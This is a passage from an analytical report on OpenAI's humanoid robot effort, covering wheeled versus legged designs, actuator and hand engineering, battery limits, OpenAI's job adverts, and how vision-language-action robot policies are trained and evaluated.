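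Companies that chose wheels tend to make a narrower argument about cost and reliability. "There is a great invention called wheels," said Leo Ma, chief executive of RoboForce, in an interview that The Decoder reported under that title. Ma thinks a humanoid design makes sense only where the human form matters enough to justify the trade-offs. RoboForce's four-wheeled Titan can lift more than humanoid models. Knutsson's *New wheeled robot says no thanks to humanoid hype* reports Genesis AI's claim that its industrial customers asked for a wheeled base. This is weaker evidence than statements from the customers themselves, because Genesis was selling a wheeled robot at the time and planned its first deployments only for the end of 2026. According to eWeek's *Genesis AI's Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs*, the premise behind Eno is that many commercial jobs depend more on handling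 things than on getting around.

Xu Xiaoshun, the SAIC-GM engineer, is a more useful source because he has to put robots on a factory floor. He worries that a robot weighing over 100 pounds could suddenly fall over, and that two-legged models break down too often, so he prefers wheeled humanoids as a transition. SAIC-GM already has a humanoid on a production line that loads more than 1,000 battery cells a day on a single shift, about 80% of what a person can do. That is impressive for a general-purpose machine, and it spares people an awkward job, but a purpose-built loader that worked at that pace would be hard to sell.

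Makers of two-legged robots have answered some of these objections. Fourier, which makes both two-legged and wheeled robots, told Li that two-legged robots have more potential across varied settings, although they are harder to put to work today and still too expensive. It sells its wheeled GRW as a complement to them. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged Digit, responded to the concern about energy by saying that the company can now use motors and control software to get the springiness that fibreglass springs gave the legs of earlier versions. On safety, the commenter said that factories already accept robots that work in a separate enclosure, and gave 24 months, or until around the autumn of 2027, as a conservative estimate for a robot that could leave it. Brooks doubted that the estimate was conservative.

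The reply about enclosures seems to me the weakest because it gives up part of the original argument. The humanoid was supposed to make it unnecessary to alter the workplace, but a factory that must build an enclosure around one has to do exactly that.

Galbot, by contrast, told Li that most of the value is in the AI model, that the same model can control wheeled, two-legged and four-legged bodies, and that customers should choose the body for the task. This view may suit OpenAI best because, if it is right, the company doesn't have to commit to one shape.

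### An example: replacing a part in a data center

Altman has said that OpenAI is working on data-center machines as well as humanoids, so a data-center repair is a reasonable test. If a memory module inside a server fails, the robot must carry a spare to the right rack, open the door, slide the server out on its rails and lift the lid. Then it must release two small clips, pull the module straight up, press the new one in evenly, and put everything back. Racks are usually about two metres tall, so the server may be near the floor or above head height.

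The table is an illustration for a hall with 200 racks. It assumes that a fixed arm costs $10,000 and can reach two racks.

| Movement | Fixed arm | Wheeled base, two arms | Two legs, two arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry the spare to the rack | No | Yes, on a flat floor | Yes, even over steps |
| Open the door and slide the server out | Only at its own two racks | Yes | Yes, while correcting its balance |
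| Reach the lowest and highest servers | Yes, if the arm is long enough | Yes, with a column that rises and folds | Lowest by crouching; highest only if tall enough |
| Swap the module | Depends on the hand and policy | Depends on the hand and policy | Depends on the hand and policy |
| Hardware cost | About $1 million for 100 arms | A little over $40,000 for one robot | Perhaps $80,000 for one robot |

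The wheeled price is for Youibot's basic model, which may not be able to do the job. The two-legged price is little more than a guess. It assumes that legs double the cost, which is roughly the difference between Memo and NEO. But the ranking doesn't depend much on either figure. Data centers have flat floors because technicians move heavy equipment on carts, so legs would add cost without solving a problem. Fixed arms are far too expensive because each would sit idle almost all the time. The hardest step, swapping the module, needs good fingers and a good control policy whatever the arms are mounted on.

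OpenAI commissions its own data centers, so it could also redesign the racks. If every failure-prone part slid out from the front like a drawer, an arm on a rail could replace it without human-like hands. The redesign would be worth the cost in a hall with thousands of identical servers, but probably not in an old building with a dozen different kinds.

### General use and repeated tasks

Altman's argument works best for places that nobody will alter and where the jobs keep changing. The clearest case is a house with stairs, where a robot may need to carry laundry upstairs, open a jar and feed the cat on the same morning. No family will rebuild its home to suit a separate machine for each job. A robot that could do all of them would be acceptable even if it was mediocre at each.

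The argument doesn't show that a humanoid is the best machine for any one job done all day. Li notes that forklifts can't climb stairs and fixed arms can't move around, yet warehouses and factories keep buying them because they do their jobs cheaply and well.

This fits awkwardly with Altman's plan to use robots for infrastructure and manufacturing before homes. Those workplaces mostly have flat floors and repeated tasks, so OpenAI's first customers would have the least use for legs. A two-legged robot in 2027 would make more sense as a step towards home use than as the best design for its planned first jobs.

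## Building the body: actuators, hands and power

Whether OpenAI's humanoid rolls or walks, it will need arms that can lift things and hands that can do useful work, and both depend on actuators. OpenAI's job adverts suggest that it is designing its own actuators, down to the copper windings in the motors, rather than buying ready-made ones.

### Inside an actuator

Electric motors are good at spinning fast and poor at pushing hard, and a robot's joints need the reverse. Suppose a robot holds a 5 kg load straight out in front of it, 0.6 m from the shoulder. The turning force, or torque, is the weight times the distance, so the load accounts for 5 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 29 newton-metres. If the arm weighs 4 kg and its centre of mass is 0.3 m out, it adds another 12. The shoulder therefore has to supply about 41 newton-metres merely to keep the arm still, and more to raise it. (This and the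 other worked examples in this section are illustrations and don't describe any particular robot.)

A motor small enough for a shoulder might sustain 0.6 newton-metres of torque, which gears can increase. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint gets 48 newton-metres if friction takes a fifth of the torque, but it turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor.

A harmonic drive is one common way to get a high gear ratio. A thin steel cup with 200 teeth around the outside sits in a rigid ring with 202 teeth on the inside. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the cup's teeth into the ring's at two opposite points. Each full turn of the plug moves the cup by only two teeth, a hundredth of a turn. The gear is compact and has almost no play, but the constant flexing eventually fatigues the steel. For knees and elbows, designers may prefer a roller screw, in which a threaded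 shaft turns among small threaded rollers and converts rotation into a strong, straight push.

The arm magnifies any slack in its joints. A tenth of a degree at the shoulder lets a hand 0.6 m away move by 1 mm, and slack in the elbow and wrist adds to that. Bearings have to keep each joint's parts aligned under loads that would bend it sideways. An encoder measures the motor's angle, and many designs add a second one after the gears, because gears twist slightly under load.

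Heat often limits how much a joint can hold. Torque rises in proportion to the current, but heat in the motor windings rises with the square of the current. Holding 10 kg instead of 5 kg raises the torque from 41 to 71 newton-metres, so the heat nearly triples, even though the arm isn't moving and the motor does no mechanical work. A joint can therefore lift far more for a few seconds than it can hold for an hour, so a payload figure means little without a duration.

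Heat also affects the software. *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) ("OpenAI is building robots again"), a Huxiu article signed "Xiaobo" that analyses OpenAI's job adverts, points out that performance loss from heat determines whether a control policy still works after two hours of continuous running. A five-minute demonstration wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Strength, weight and giving way

Gearing makes a robot's arm feel heavier to anything it touches. Anyone who pushes on the arm has to spin the motor a hundred times as fast as the arm moves, so the inertia of the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) is multiplied by 100 × 100, or 10,000. Even a light rotor, with an inertia of 0.00003 kg·m², makes the hand act as if it had 0.8 kg of extra mass, on top of about 1.3 kg for the arm itself. In a collision, all of this mass acts on whatever the arm hits before any software can react, and the gear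 teeth take the same shock.

At a ratio of 10 to 1 the multiplier is only 100, so the joint gives way much more easily. But the motor must then produce ten times the torque, so it has to be wider and heavier. An extra kilogram at the elbow, 0.3 m out from the shoulder, adds about 3 newton-metres to the torque the shoulder must supply, and the torso and legs have to carry the weight too.

Designers can also keep the high ratio and measure torque at the joint, so that software makes the joint yield when something pushes it, though always slightly late. Or they can put a spring between the gears and the limb, which softens impacts but makes precise positioning harder. A hip that supports the whole robot and a wrist used to feel for a small clip will probably need different designs.

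OpenAI's engineers have to make the same choices. *Actuator Design Engineer*, an OpenAI job advert copied on Built In, lists duties that include weighing torque density (roughly, torque per kilogram) against bandwidth (how quickly the joint can follow changing commands), backdrivability (how easily an outside push can turn it), inertia, heat and cost, among other things. Backdrivability matters much more for a robot that has to press a memory module into a slot, or work next to a technician, than for an arm behind a fence.

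### Hands: tendons, gears and touch

A hand has the same problems in much less space. If a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, the knuckle needs 0.8 newton-metres of torque. That is more than the shoulder motor in the earlier example could supply without gears.

The designer can put small geared motors in the hand. This is fairly easy to simulate, and a technician may be able to replace one broken finger. But the motors have to be tiny, and every knock goes straight into their gear teeth. The alternative is to put the motors in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons. The fingers can then be slim and light, and the forearm has room for stronger motors. But a tendon that runs 1 cm from the knuckle's axis has to pull with 80 newtons to produce that same 0.8 newton-metres, and it rubs, stretches and frays. It also has to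 cross the wrist, so bending the wrist can change the tension in every finger. OpenAI ran into such problems in its Dactyl project, which used a tendon-driven hand that kept breaking and was poorly modelled in simulation.

Wear on robot hands is easy to underestimate. A robot that grasps something every ten seconds makes 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift and 720,000 in a working year of 250 days. A hand that failed after 10,000 grasps would probably get through any demonstration but last less than four such shifts.

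Touch sensors have to survive the same treatment. They need to be thin and soft enough to cover a curved fingertip, and their wires bend with every grasp. In an August 2026 advert, OpenAI (2026) sought an engineer for "novel tactile, proprioceptive and force sensor solutions" ("proprioceptive" means sensing the position of the robot's own limbs). A related opening, summarised beside a repost of OpenAI's *Actuator Gear Design Engineer*, was for a designer of "soft goods", meaning flexible and compliant parts. These could equally be fingertip pads or padding for the body.

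### Tesla's trouble with the hand and forearm

Tesla has been working on Optimus for about five years, and the hands are still delaying it. Milan Kovac, who led the robot's engineering until June 2025, said Tesla had moved actuators into the forearm for better precision. According to Digitimes, this added weight and led Tesla to look for lighter materials. Moving the same motors closer to the shoulder would have made the arm easier to hold up, so the extra weight presumably came from larger motors or from the new transmission, which combines tendons with ball screws (like roller screws, but with balls instead of rollers). Around the time Kovac left, Tesla paused its purchases of parts and began a major hardware redesign.

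By October 2025 Tesla had a stock of Optimus bodies without hands or forearms and no clear date for finishing them, according to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025). TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges* adds that Tesla had already cut its production target for the year after engineers called it unrealistic. Both articles rely on reporting by The Information, so they are not independent, but Musk confirmed the difficulties on a podcast.

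Musk has since been fairly open about the reasons. In a January 2026 post reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote that early production of Optimus and Tesla's driverless Cybercab would be "agonizingly slow" because "almost everything is new". On Tesla's July earnings call, he said that the robot had almost no supply chain, least of all for hand components, so Tesla would have to create one or make much of it in-house, according to 中财网's *马斯克称特斯拉Optimus最大挑战在于打造灵巧双手* (2026) ("Musk says Tesla Optimus's biggest challenge is building dexterous hands").

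*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk moved the target for customer deliveries to late 2027 and blamed the hands, durability and AI. Tesla makes electric motors by the million, but more than a year after the forearm redesign it still had not got the robot's hands right. Lambert adds that XPENG and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles.

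Most of this concerns Tesla's effort to make durable hands in quantity. OpenAI could have a few pairs built by hand for 2027, which is much easier. It could also choose a demonstration that barely needs hands, such as kung fu. Musk posted a video of Optimus practising kung fu in early October 2025, while Tesla was accumulating robot bodies without hands.

### Batteries

A 2 kWh battery lasts four hours if the robot draws 500 watts on average. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a plausible figure for a finished pack, the battery would weigh 10 kg. Manufacturers usually hold back some of the charge to protect the cells, and if the robot can use only 80% of it, it would run for a little over three hours. Doubling the battery wouldn't double the running time, because the robot would have another 10 kg to carry.

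Very little of this energy goes into useful lifting. Raising 5 kg by one metre takes 49 joules, and the battery holds 7.2 million, enough for about 147,000 lifts. A robot making one such lift every ten seconds would make 1,440 in four hours, or about 1% of the charge. The rest goes to holding the arms and body up, friction in the gears, computing, sensors and waste heat.

A more efficient actuator makes the robot stronger and lets it run longer on each charge. TrendForce, a market research firm, reached a similar conclusion about Optimus in an analysis carried by I-Connect007. It expected AI to help somewhat by planning movements better, but said the basic bottleneck was the efficiency of the joint motors and transmissions.

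The battery, wiring and motor electronics also have to handle peaks far above the 500-watt average, because a walking robot that stumbles may need several kilowatts for a fraction of a second. On an eight-hour shift, the robot would need at least one fresh battery pack or a long break to charge.

### What OpenAI's job adverts reveal

Altman talked about making actuators before he promised a humanoid. In April 2026, he said on a podcast with Greg Brockman that OpenAI would go so far as to produce its own actuators for robots, according to the show notes for Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). The notes paraphrase the remark, which came up in a discussion of American manufacturing, so the wording may not be his. OpenAI soon acted on the idea. Its job listing *Actuator Design Engineer* (2026) is dated 28 May on one investor's job board, three days before Altman's public hiring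 post.

OpenAI's advert for a *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping* is the clearest sign of custom hardware. The new hire would design stators and rotors (the fixed and spinning parts of a motor), the thin steel sheets inside them, and the tools for winding the wire. The advert also calls for "repeatable low-volume builds", which suggests that the motors were still prototypes. Separate openings for gear and electromagnetic designers also suggest custom hardware.

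OpenAI also wants to test the actuators it designs. Its advert for a *Mechanical Engineer, Dynamometer and Actuator Testing Infrastructure* covers rigs for testing torque, heat, durability, backdriving and failure. A dynamometer drives or brakes a motor while measuring its output. The rigs' fixtures are meant to allow quick changes between "actuator and motor variants", so OpenAI evidently hadn't settled on one design. Its advert for an *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure* refers to a "growing dyno lab", so at least part of the lab probably existed already.

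Neither of these two titles was among the 23 robot-related openings on OpenAI's careers page in August, but by 19 September Xiaobo was describing both jobs. OpenAI was already looking for someone to test motors for uses that included humanoid robotics in a 2025 advert that The Rundown AI reposted, so it is doubtful that the actuators moved from design to testing in those weeks.

OpenAI's *Firmware Lead, Robotics* role covers the low-level software on the robot's own chips. The person hired would design watchdogs, which step in when a program freezes, and safe states, which the robot falls back to after a fault. Safe states are hard to design for a two-legged robot because it falls over if the power is cut. The team description includes "co-design between robotics hardware and ML research", which is similar to Brett Adcock's reason for taking Figure's AI in-house.

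The supply-chain job goes furthest beyond research. *Technical Commodity Manager* describes research and development now, the introduction of a new product next and high-volume manufacturing after that. OpenAI also tells applicants, "You won't be inheriting a mature system", so the work was still at an early stage more than a year after the company advertised for a "founding" supply-chain manager in *Supply Chain Lead, Robotics* (May 2025).

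Guy Hoffman, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cornell University, read all 27 of the autumn adverts for Business Insider and concluded that OpenAI was assembling a custom robot design team. According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工* ("OpenAI once said it would make only the brain, and now it is hiring 27 people to build the body"), Hoffman thought that mentions of laser rangefinders and batteries vaguely hinted at a mobile robot without a cable. He couldn't tell whether it would have wheels or legs. He inferred from the small number of electronics jobs that OpenAI would buy its cameras, microphones and laser scanners ready-made. That seems right for those parts, but the August advert for new touch sensors is an exception.

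### What the adverts cannot prove

A job advert shows that a company wants to hire someone, but not that it hired them, that the part works or that anyone will put it in a humanoid. The actuator adverts never mention a humanoid, and the phrase in their team description is "a broad range of robotic form factors", so the same motors could end up in a data-center machine. Not every phrase is a clue to the design either, since the gear advert repeats much of the actuator design advert almost word for word, including the list of quantities to trade off.

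Plans described in job adverts can also come to nothing. McKay's *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs* noted that OpenAI's first robotics hardware adverts, in early 2025, hinted at production of more than a million units. OpenAI has still not disclosed a prototype. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids* warned against treating an earlier batch of openings as evidence that a humanoid product was imminent, and the warning applies to the later openings too.

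The purpose of the custom actuators is debatable. 钛媒体 suggests that OpenAI's robots are mainly instruments for recording data, and that a better motor is worth its price because it produces cleaner recordings. This would explain why OpenAI has set no production target, but it doesn't fit well with a supply-chain advert that mentions future high-volume manufacturing. OpenAI may not have decided what the robots are for. In March 2026, Adcock said that OpenAI could not keep up the daily presence that hardware work requires and tended to use simulation instead. Adcock is a competitor, but Tesla's experience supports his point about daily presence.

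It is unclear which openings survived the reorganisation of November 2026. Zhong Chen reports that an OpenAI engineer counted 15, but gives no job titles. Song found robotics jobs paying up to $485,000 still on the website on 15 November. That figure is above the $445,000 ceiling for the actuator design job, so it probably refers to a different role. Both reports show that some robotics hiring continued, but not whether the gear, test-rig and supply-chain jobs were still open. Copies of those adverts describe "our Robotics team", which no longer exists, so they must date from before the change.

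### The price of a joint, and where the parts come from

Actuators can make up 40 to 60% of what a humanoid's parts cost, according to a McKinsey estimate that reached humanoid.guide by way of Forbes. What that means for a single actuator depends heavily on the size of the bill and the number of joints:

| Total parts bill | Actuators sharing the cost | Cost of each at 40 to 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
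| $50,000 | 28, without the hands | About $700 to $1,070 |
| $50,000 | 52, with 12 more in each hand | About $385 to $575 |
| $15,000 | 28, without the hands | About $215 to $320 |

A household robot would have to roughly match the last row. 1X's NEO costs about $20,000, and that price has to cover assembly, repairs and profit as well as parts. A few hundred dollars per joint has to buy a precise gearbox, a motor, bearings, two encoders and their electronics, which leaves little room for waste. A demonstration robot doesn't have these limits, so OpenAI could spend $10,000 on every joint.

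A company that designs its own actuators still depends on suppliers. According to humanoid.guide, only a limited number of manufacturers can make harmonic drives and roller screws accurately enough, and the rare-earth magnets in compact motors depend heavily on Chinese processing. In Gadget Review's *OpenAI Is Building a Humanoid Robot*, De Boer puts the Chinese share of key components at 90%, though that figure depends on which components count as key. OpenAI can replace a bought gearbox with its own design if it finds a manufacturer that can cut the gear teeth, but avoiding rare-earth magnets would mean accepting heavier or weaker motors.

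OpenAI seems to know this. Earlier in 2026 it issued a request for proposals to American manufacturers that listed gearboxes, motors and power electronics for advanced robotics among the supplies it wanted to strengthen, according to Xiaobo. The commodity manager's duties also include spotting parts that only one supplier can provide. The urgency of the problem depends on how many robots OpenAI wants. If each robot had 28 motors, with 100 grams of magnets in each motor, ten demonstration robots would need 28 kg, which OpenAI could order from a distributor. The million units in the early adverts would need 2,800 tonnes.

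## Training the brain on robot data

Most robot companies create a policy by recording people or robots doing a task, training a model to copy the recordings, and then letting the robot improve with practice. OpenAI set up its data-collection laboratory in San Francisco for this kind of work. It has since become more confident in general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, but models trained specifically for robots are still the standard for comparison.

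### From camera images to joint movements

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail, from Physical Intelligence, the company Sergey Levine co-founded. Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot running π0.7 to clean the kitchen, and the next step is to open the fridge.

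1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply pictures from the last few seconds. Sensors supply the positions of the joints.
2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) processes the pictures together with the text "clean the kitchen" and "open the fridge door". Physical Intelligence started from Google's Gemma 3, which already knew a good deal about fridges and handles.
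3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers for the next 50 positions of the arms. It corrects them in five passes, drawing on the larger model's results, until they form a plausible movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of those positions. Most of the company's robots get through 50 a second, so this takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.
5. The model takes in fresh images and computes another second of movement.

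The random start in step 3 keeps the model from averaging different ways of doing the same task. If half the people in the recordings reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, the average movement would go straight into the cup. Different random numbers lead the model to one side or the other.

A humanoid also has to stay upright, and a half-second delay is too long for that. The faster of the two networks in Figure's *Helix* outputs movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, with only 10 million parameters, that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. This network learned to coordinate the body and keep the robot balanced by reproducing more than 1,000 hours of human motion in simulation.

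### Imitation, then practice

In imitation learning, the model is given one moment from a recording and trained to assign a high probability to the movement that came next. Formally, training maximises the average of log π(a | o, c), where π is the model's probability for the recorded movement a, given what the robot had just sensed, o, and the instruction, c. Because the model learns from recordings, nobody has to define a handle or a well-folded shirt for it.

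A well-known weakness of copying is that a small error can put the gripper somewhere no demonstrator put it. The model then has no example to follow, so its next error is likely to be bigger. For this reason, Physical Intelligence also trains on failed attempts and on recordings of a person stepping in to correct the robot. People score each recording from 1 to 5 for quality and mark the mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

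The labels matter a lot. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding poorer recordings could make the robot worse without the labels, but it kept improving with them. This should encourage anyone hoping to learn from robots at work, because much of the data they record will be mediocre.

Reinforcement learning comes after imitation. A robot that has already learned by imitation succeeds fairly often, so training has successes to reward. OpenAI's Dactyl hand learned from scratch and needed years of simulated time. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. It then added recordings of these specialists at work to the training data for π0.7, a general model, which performed about as well as each specialist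 and was faster at laundry and boxes.

Levine told Peterman that practice of this kind should take robots from 95% to nearly 100%, but that the problem is not yet solved. He also described a 13-hour run in which an earlier model made espresso. The robot wiped up coffee grounds it had spilled, but a person had told it to clean the machine, and someone updated its instructions about every five minutes.

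### World models and the Sora plan

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene. Given a picture of a closed fridge and the words "open the fridge door", it might generate a picture of the fridge with its door open. Engineers can give that picture to the policy as a target. They can also use a world model to compare the likely results of several movements before the robot makes one, or to generate simulated practice for reinforcement learning.

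OpenAI's earlier plan to build on Sora relied on this ability. A model that generates a convincing video of someone pouring water must have learned something about how jugs tilt and water falls, so OpenAI could hope to use its scarce robot data mainly to teach the model to turn that knowledge into motor commands.

π0.7 is fairly good evidence that the idea can work. Its world model began as BAGEL, an off-the-shelf model for generating and editing images. At least every four seconds, it produces pictures of what the cameras should see shortly. The policy then only has to find the movement that leads from the present picture to the next one, and Ai and colleagues found that it learned much faster with such pictures. In one test they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although all its examples went the other way. The generated pictures were critical to its success.

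They help with unfamiliar robots too. Levine pointed out that getting the joint angles right is hard when a new kind of arm folds a shirt, but generating an image of the arm doing it is much easier. The model has already seen that arm in many positions and shirts at every stage of folding.

But images leave out information a robot needs, such as force. A firm grip on an egg and a slightly firmer one look the same until the shell cracks. A generated video can also look right but be physically wrong. These models are also large. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters and π0.7 about 5 billion, so Physical Intelligence runs them in parallel to let the arms keep moving while each image is generated.

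### Where the examples come from

Teleoperation gives the most direct examples because it records the movements the robot has to reproduce, but it is slow and takes skill. Ai and colleagues note that it costs substantially more on heavy industrial arms than on light ones.

Generalist AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, collects most of its training data without robots. People wear pincer-like devices on their hands while doing ordinary tasks, and the devices record the motion and the view. According to trendflows' *The 99% Line*, which cites Humanoids Daily, the company's collection grew from about 270,000 hours in November 2025 to more than 500,000 by spring 2026.

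Video of people is even easier to collect. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than 1 million hours of first-person video. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with over 100,000 homes, and reported that its robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. Figure has since decided to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*.

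Figure calls the resulting dataset Index. It grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and tested its robot's housework in each"). At a steady rate, that would be about 18 million hours a year, so spending a billion dollars on them would work out to roughly $54 an hour. The estimate is crude because the rate will probably change and the budget may cover more than payments to the people filming, but human video may still cost more than it seems to.

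| Source | Cost | Amount | Closeness to the real task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | High: a skilled person and a robot for every hour | 200,000 hours a year from 100 people | Same body and same movements |
| Gloves and hand-worn grippers | Lower: a person and a fairly cheap device | Over 500,000 hours at Generalist | Close for the hands, less so for the rest of the body |
| Human video | No robot needed, but perhaps $54 an hour at Figure | Over 1 million hours at Dyna | Real tasks and real homes, but a different body and no record of force |
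| Simulation | Computing and engineers' time | Almost unlimited | Good for balance, weaker for cloth, liquids and delicate contact |
| Robots at work | Low if customers pay for the work | Depends on the fleet | The real task, but often the same one all day |

Companies disagree about the order in which to use these sources. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested robots in four kinds of situation that appeared only in recordings of people. Adding those recordings helped only after the model had learned from sufficiently varied robot data. Levine concludes that robot data should come first, with video of people added afterward. Figure did the opposite with its Helix 2.5 model, training it from random numbers, first on Index and then on examples of its particular tasks.

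### Results on familiar tasks

Robots succeed most often on tasks they have been specifically trained to do. Generalist's GEN-1, announced in April 2026, succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for its predecessor, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). After initial training on half a million hours of data, it needs only about one hour of robot data for each new task.

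Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without any intervention. That is impressive, but a robot that failed once in 100 attempts could still plausibly fold 200 boxes in a row. At that failure rate, a robot folding one box a minute would need help several times a day. According to The Robot Report, Generalist accepts that some jobs require a success rate above 99%.

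π0.7 often exceeds 90% on tasks in its training data, a list that includes peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag. All of its robots have simple two-fingered grippers.

Robots do much worse with human-like hands than with simple grippers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control the whole body of Apptronik's Apollo 2, a humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom in each hand. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the robot walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf, but gives no success rates or hours of data. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a chart DeepMind published elsewhere shows 89.6% success on precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 40% on a ziplock bag task with the five-fingered hand. The tasks differ, so the gap isn't purely due to the hands, but DeepMind writes in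 the caption that multi-finger work "remains challenging".

The 40% may already be out of date, because DeepMind released a successor on 10 November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists dexterity, reliability and faster learning among DeepMind's aims for the model.

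DeepMind has made more progress on transferring skills between robots. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a way to learn from different robots' combined recordings. With the 2026 version, a new two-armed robot typically needs fewer than 200 examples. If OpenAI can do the same, the recordings from its Franka arms will still be useful when it has a humanoid.

### Results in unfamiliar homes

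Success rates drop when the task or the place is new. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed most of them. Across their experiments, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks and on known tasks with a robot that had never done them.

In one of these tests, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though Physical Intelligence had no laundry recordings from those arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, against 80.6% for ten of the company's best teleoperators, who were also trying the task on those arms for the first time. The researchers admit that the dataset is so large that they can't always tell whether a task is new to the model.

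The robot still needs help with longer tasks. It could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken instructions, and that model guided the robot about as well as the person had.

Figure has run the largest test in homes. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and posted four hours of video from them. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in its task data.

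To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends a robot into strangers' homes empty-handed for the first time"). An otherwise identical model without the Index training succeeded in 9%. If the rate for tidying alone was also about 56%, the robot handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time.

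Not everyone accepts that this is generalisation. The dispute is in the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) ("Figure AI claims to have found a scaling law for robots, but its peers say it can't generalise at all"). "Can't generalise at all" seems too harsh, because the robot made beds in houses it had never entered, which shows that it can cope with new rooms and objects. But Figure had trained it to do all three chores in other places, so the test doesn't show that it can take on new kinds of work. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a "substantial gap" between such results and dependable housework.

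### Will more data be enough?

The optimists expect robots to improve as language models did, fairly predictably with more data and computing power. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that success rates rose with the amount of general data, even though each model then got only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% fits this pattern, and Dyna also claims a scaling law.

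Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has raised the best-known doubt about whether robots have enough training data. In 2025 he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have far less data than that. At 24 hours a day, the reading would take about 876 million hours. Generalist's half a million hours of data is less than a thousandth of that, and even Figure would need almost 50 years to collect 876 million hours at its current rate. Goldberg suggests using conventional engineering to get robots doing useful work sooner, and collecting data while they work.

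But robots don't have to learn everything from robot data. π0.7 got its knowledge of language and everyday objects from Gemma 3, so it needed robot recordings mostly to learn movement. Goldberg's comparison is also loose, because nobody knows how many hours of reading are as useful for training as an hour of folding. His figure shows how far robotics is from the scale of language models, but not how much data a useful robot needs.

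The variety of the robot data may matter more than the amount. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 became much worse at new tasks when they removed the most varied fifth of their robot data. Removing a random fifth did far less harm.

Rodney Brooks objects that video leaves out touch, and more video wouldn't answer that objection. The best reply is probably π0.7, which makes espresso, slices courgettes and folds boxes, even though Ai and colleagues list only camera images and joint positions as its inputs. Joint positions can give a faint indication of force, because an arm that presses on something stops short of its target.

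But π0.7 does all this with two-fingered grippers, and Brooks's argument is about human hands. DeepMind's score of 40% on the ziplock bag fits his argument well. More of the same kind of data will probably be enough for a robot that picks up, carries, folds and inserts things with simple grippers. There is still little evidence that it will be enough for a robot with humanlike fingers. OpenAI is looking for an engineer to develop new touch sensors, which suggests that it doesn't expect cameras to be enough.

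Levine is optimistic but doesn't think robotics scales predictably yet. He told Peterman that researchers are still working out what to scale, which makes the pace of progress hard to forecast.

### What a fleet would add

In the Huxiu article on OpenAI's job adverts, Xiaobo extends the data argument for building robots by saying that whoever designs the body largely decides what the dataset contains. If OpenAI also put the robots in its own data centers, it would control the machines, the tasks and the recordings.

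A fleet of robots can record far more hours of data than a laboratory of teleoperators. A hundred teleoperators, about as many people as worked in OpenAI's laboratory in early 2026, produce 200,000 hours a year if each records for 2,000 hours. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day produce 5.8 million hours a year, 29 times as many. If customers pay for the robots' work, the data costs very little extra.

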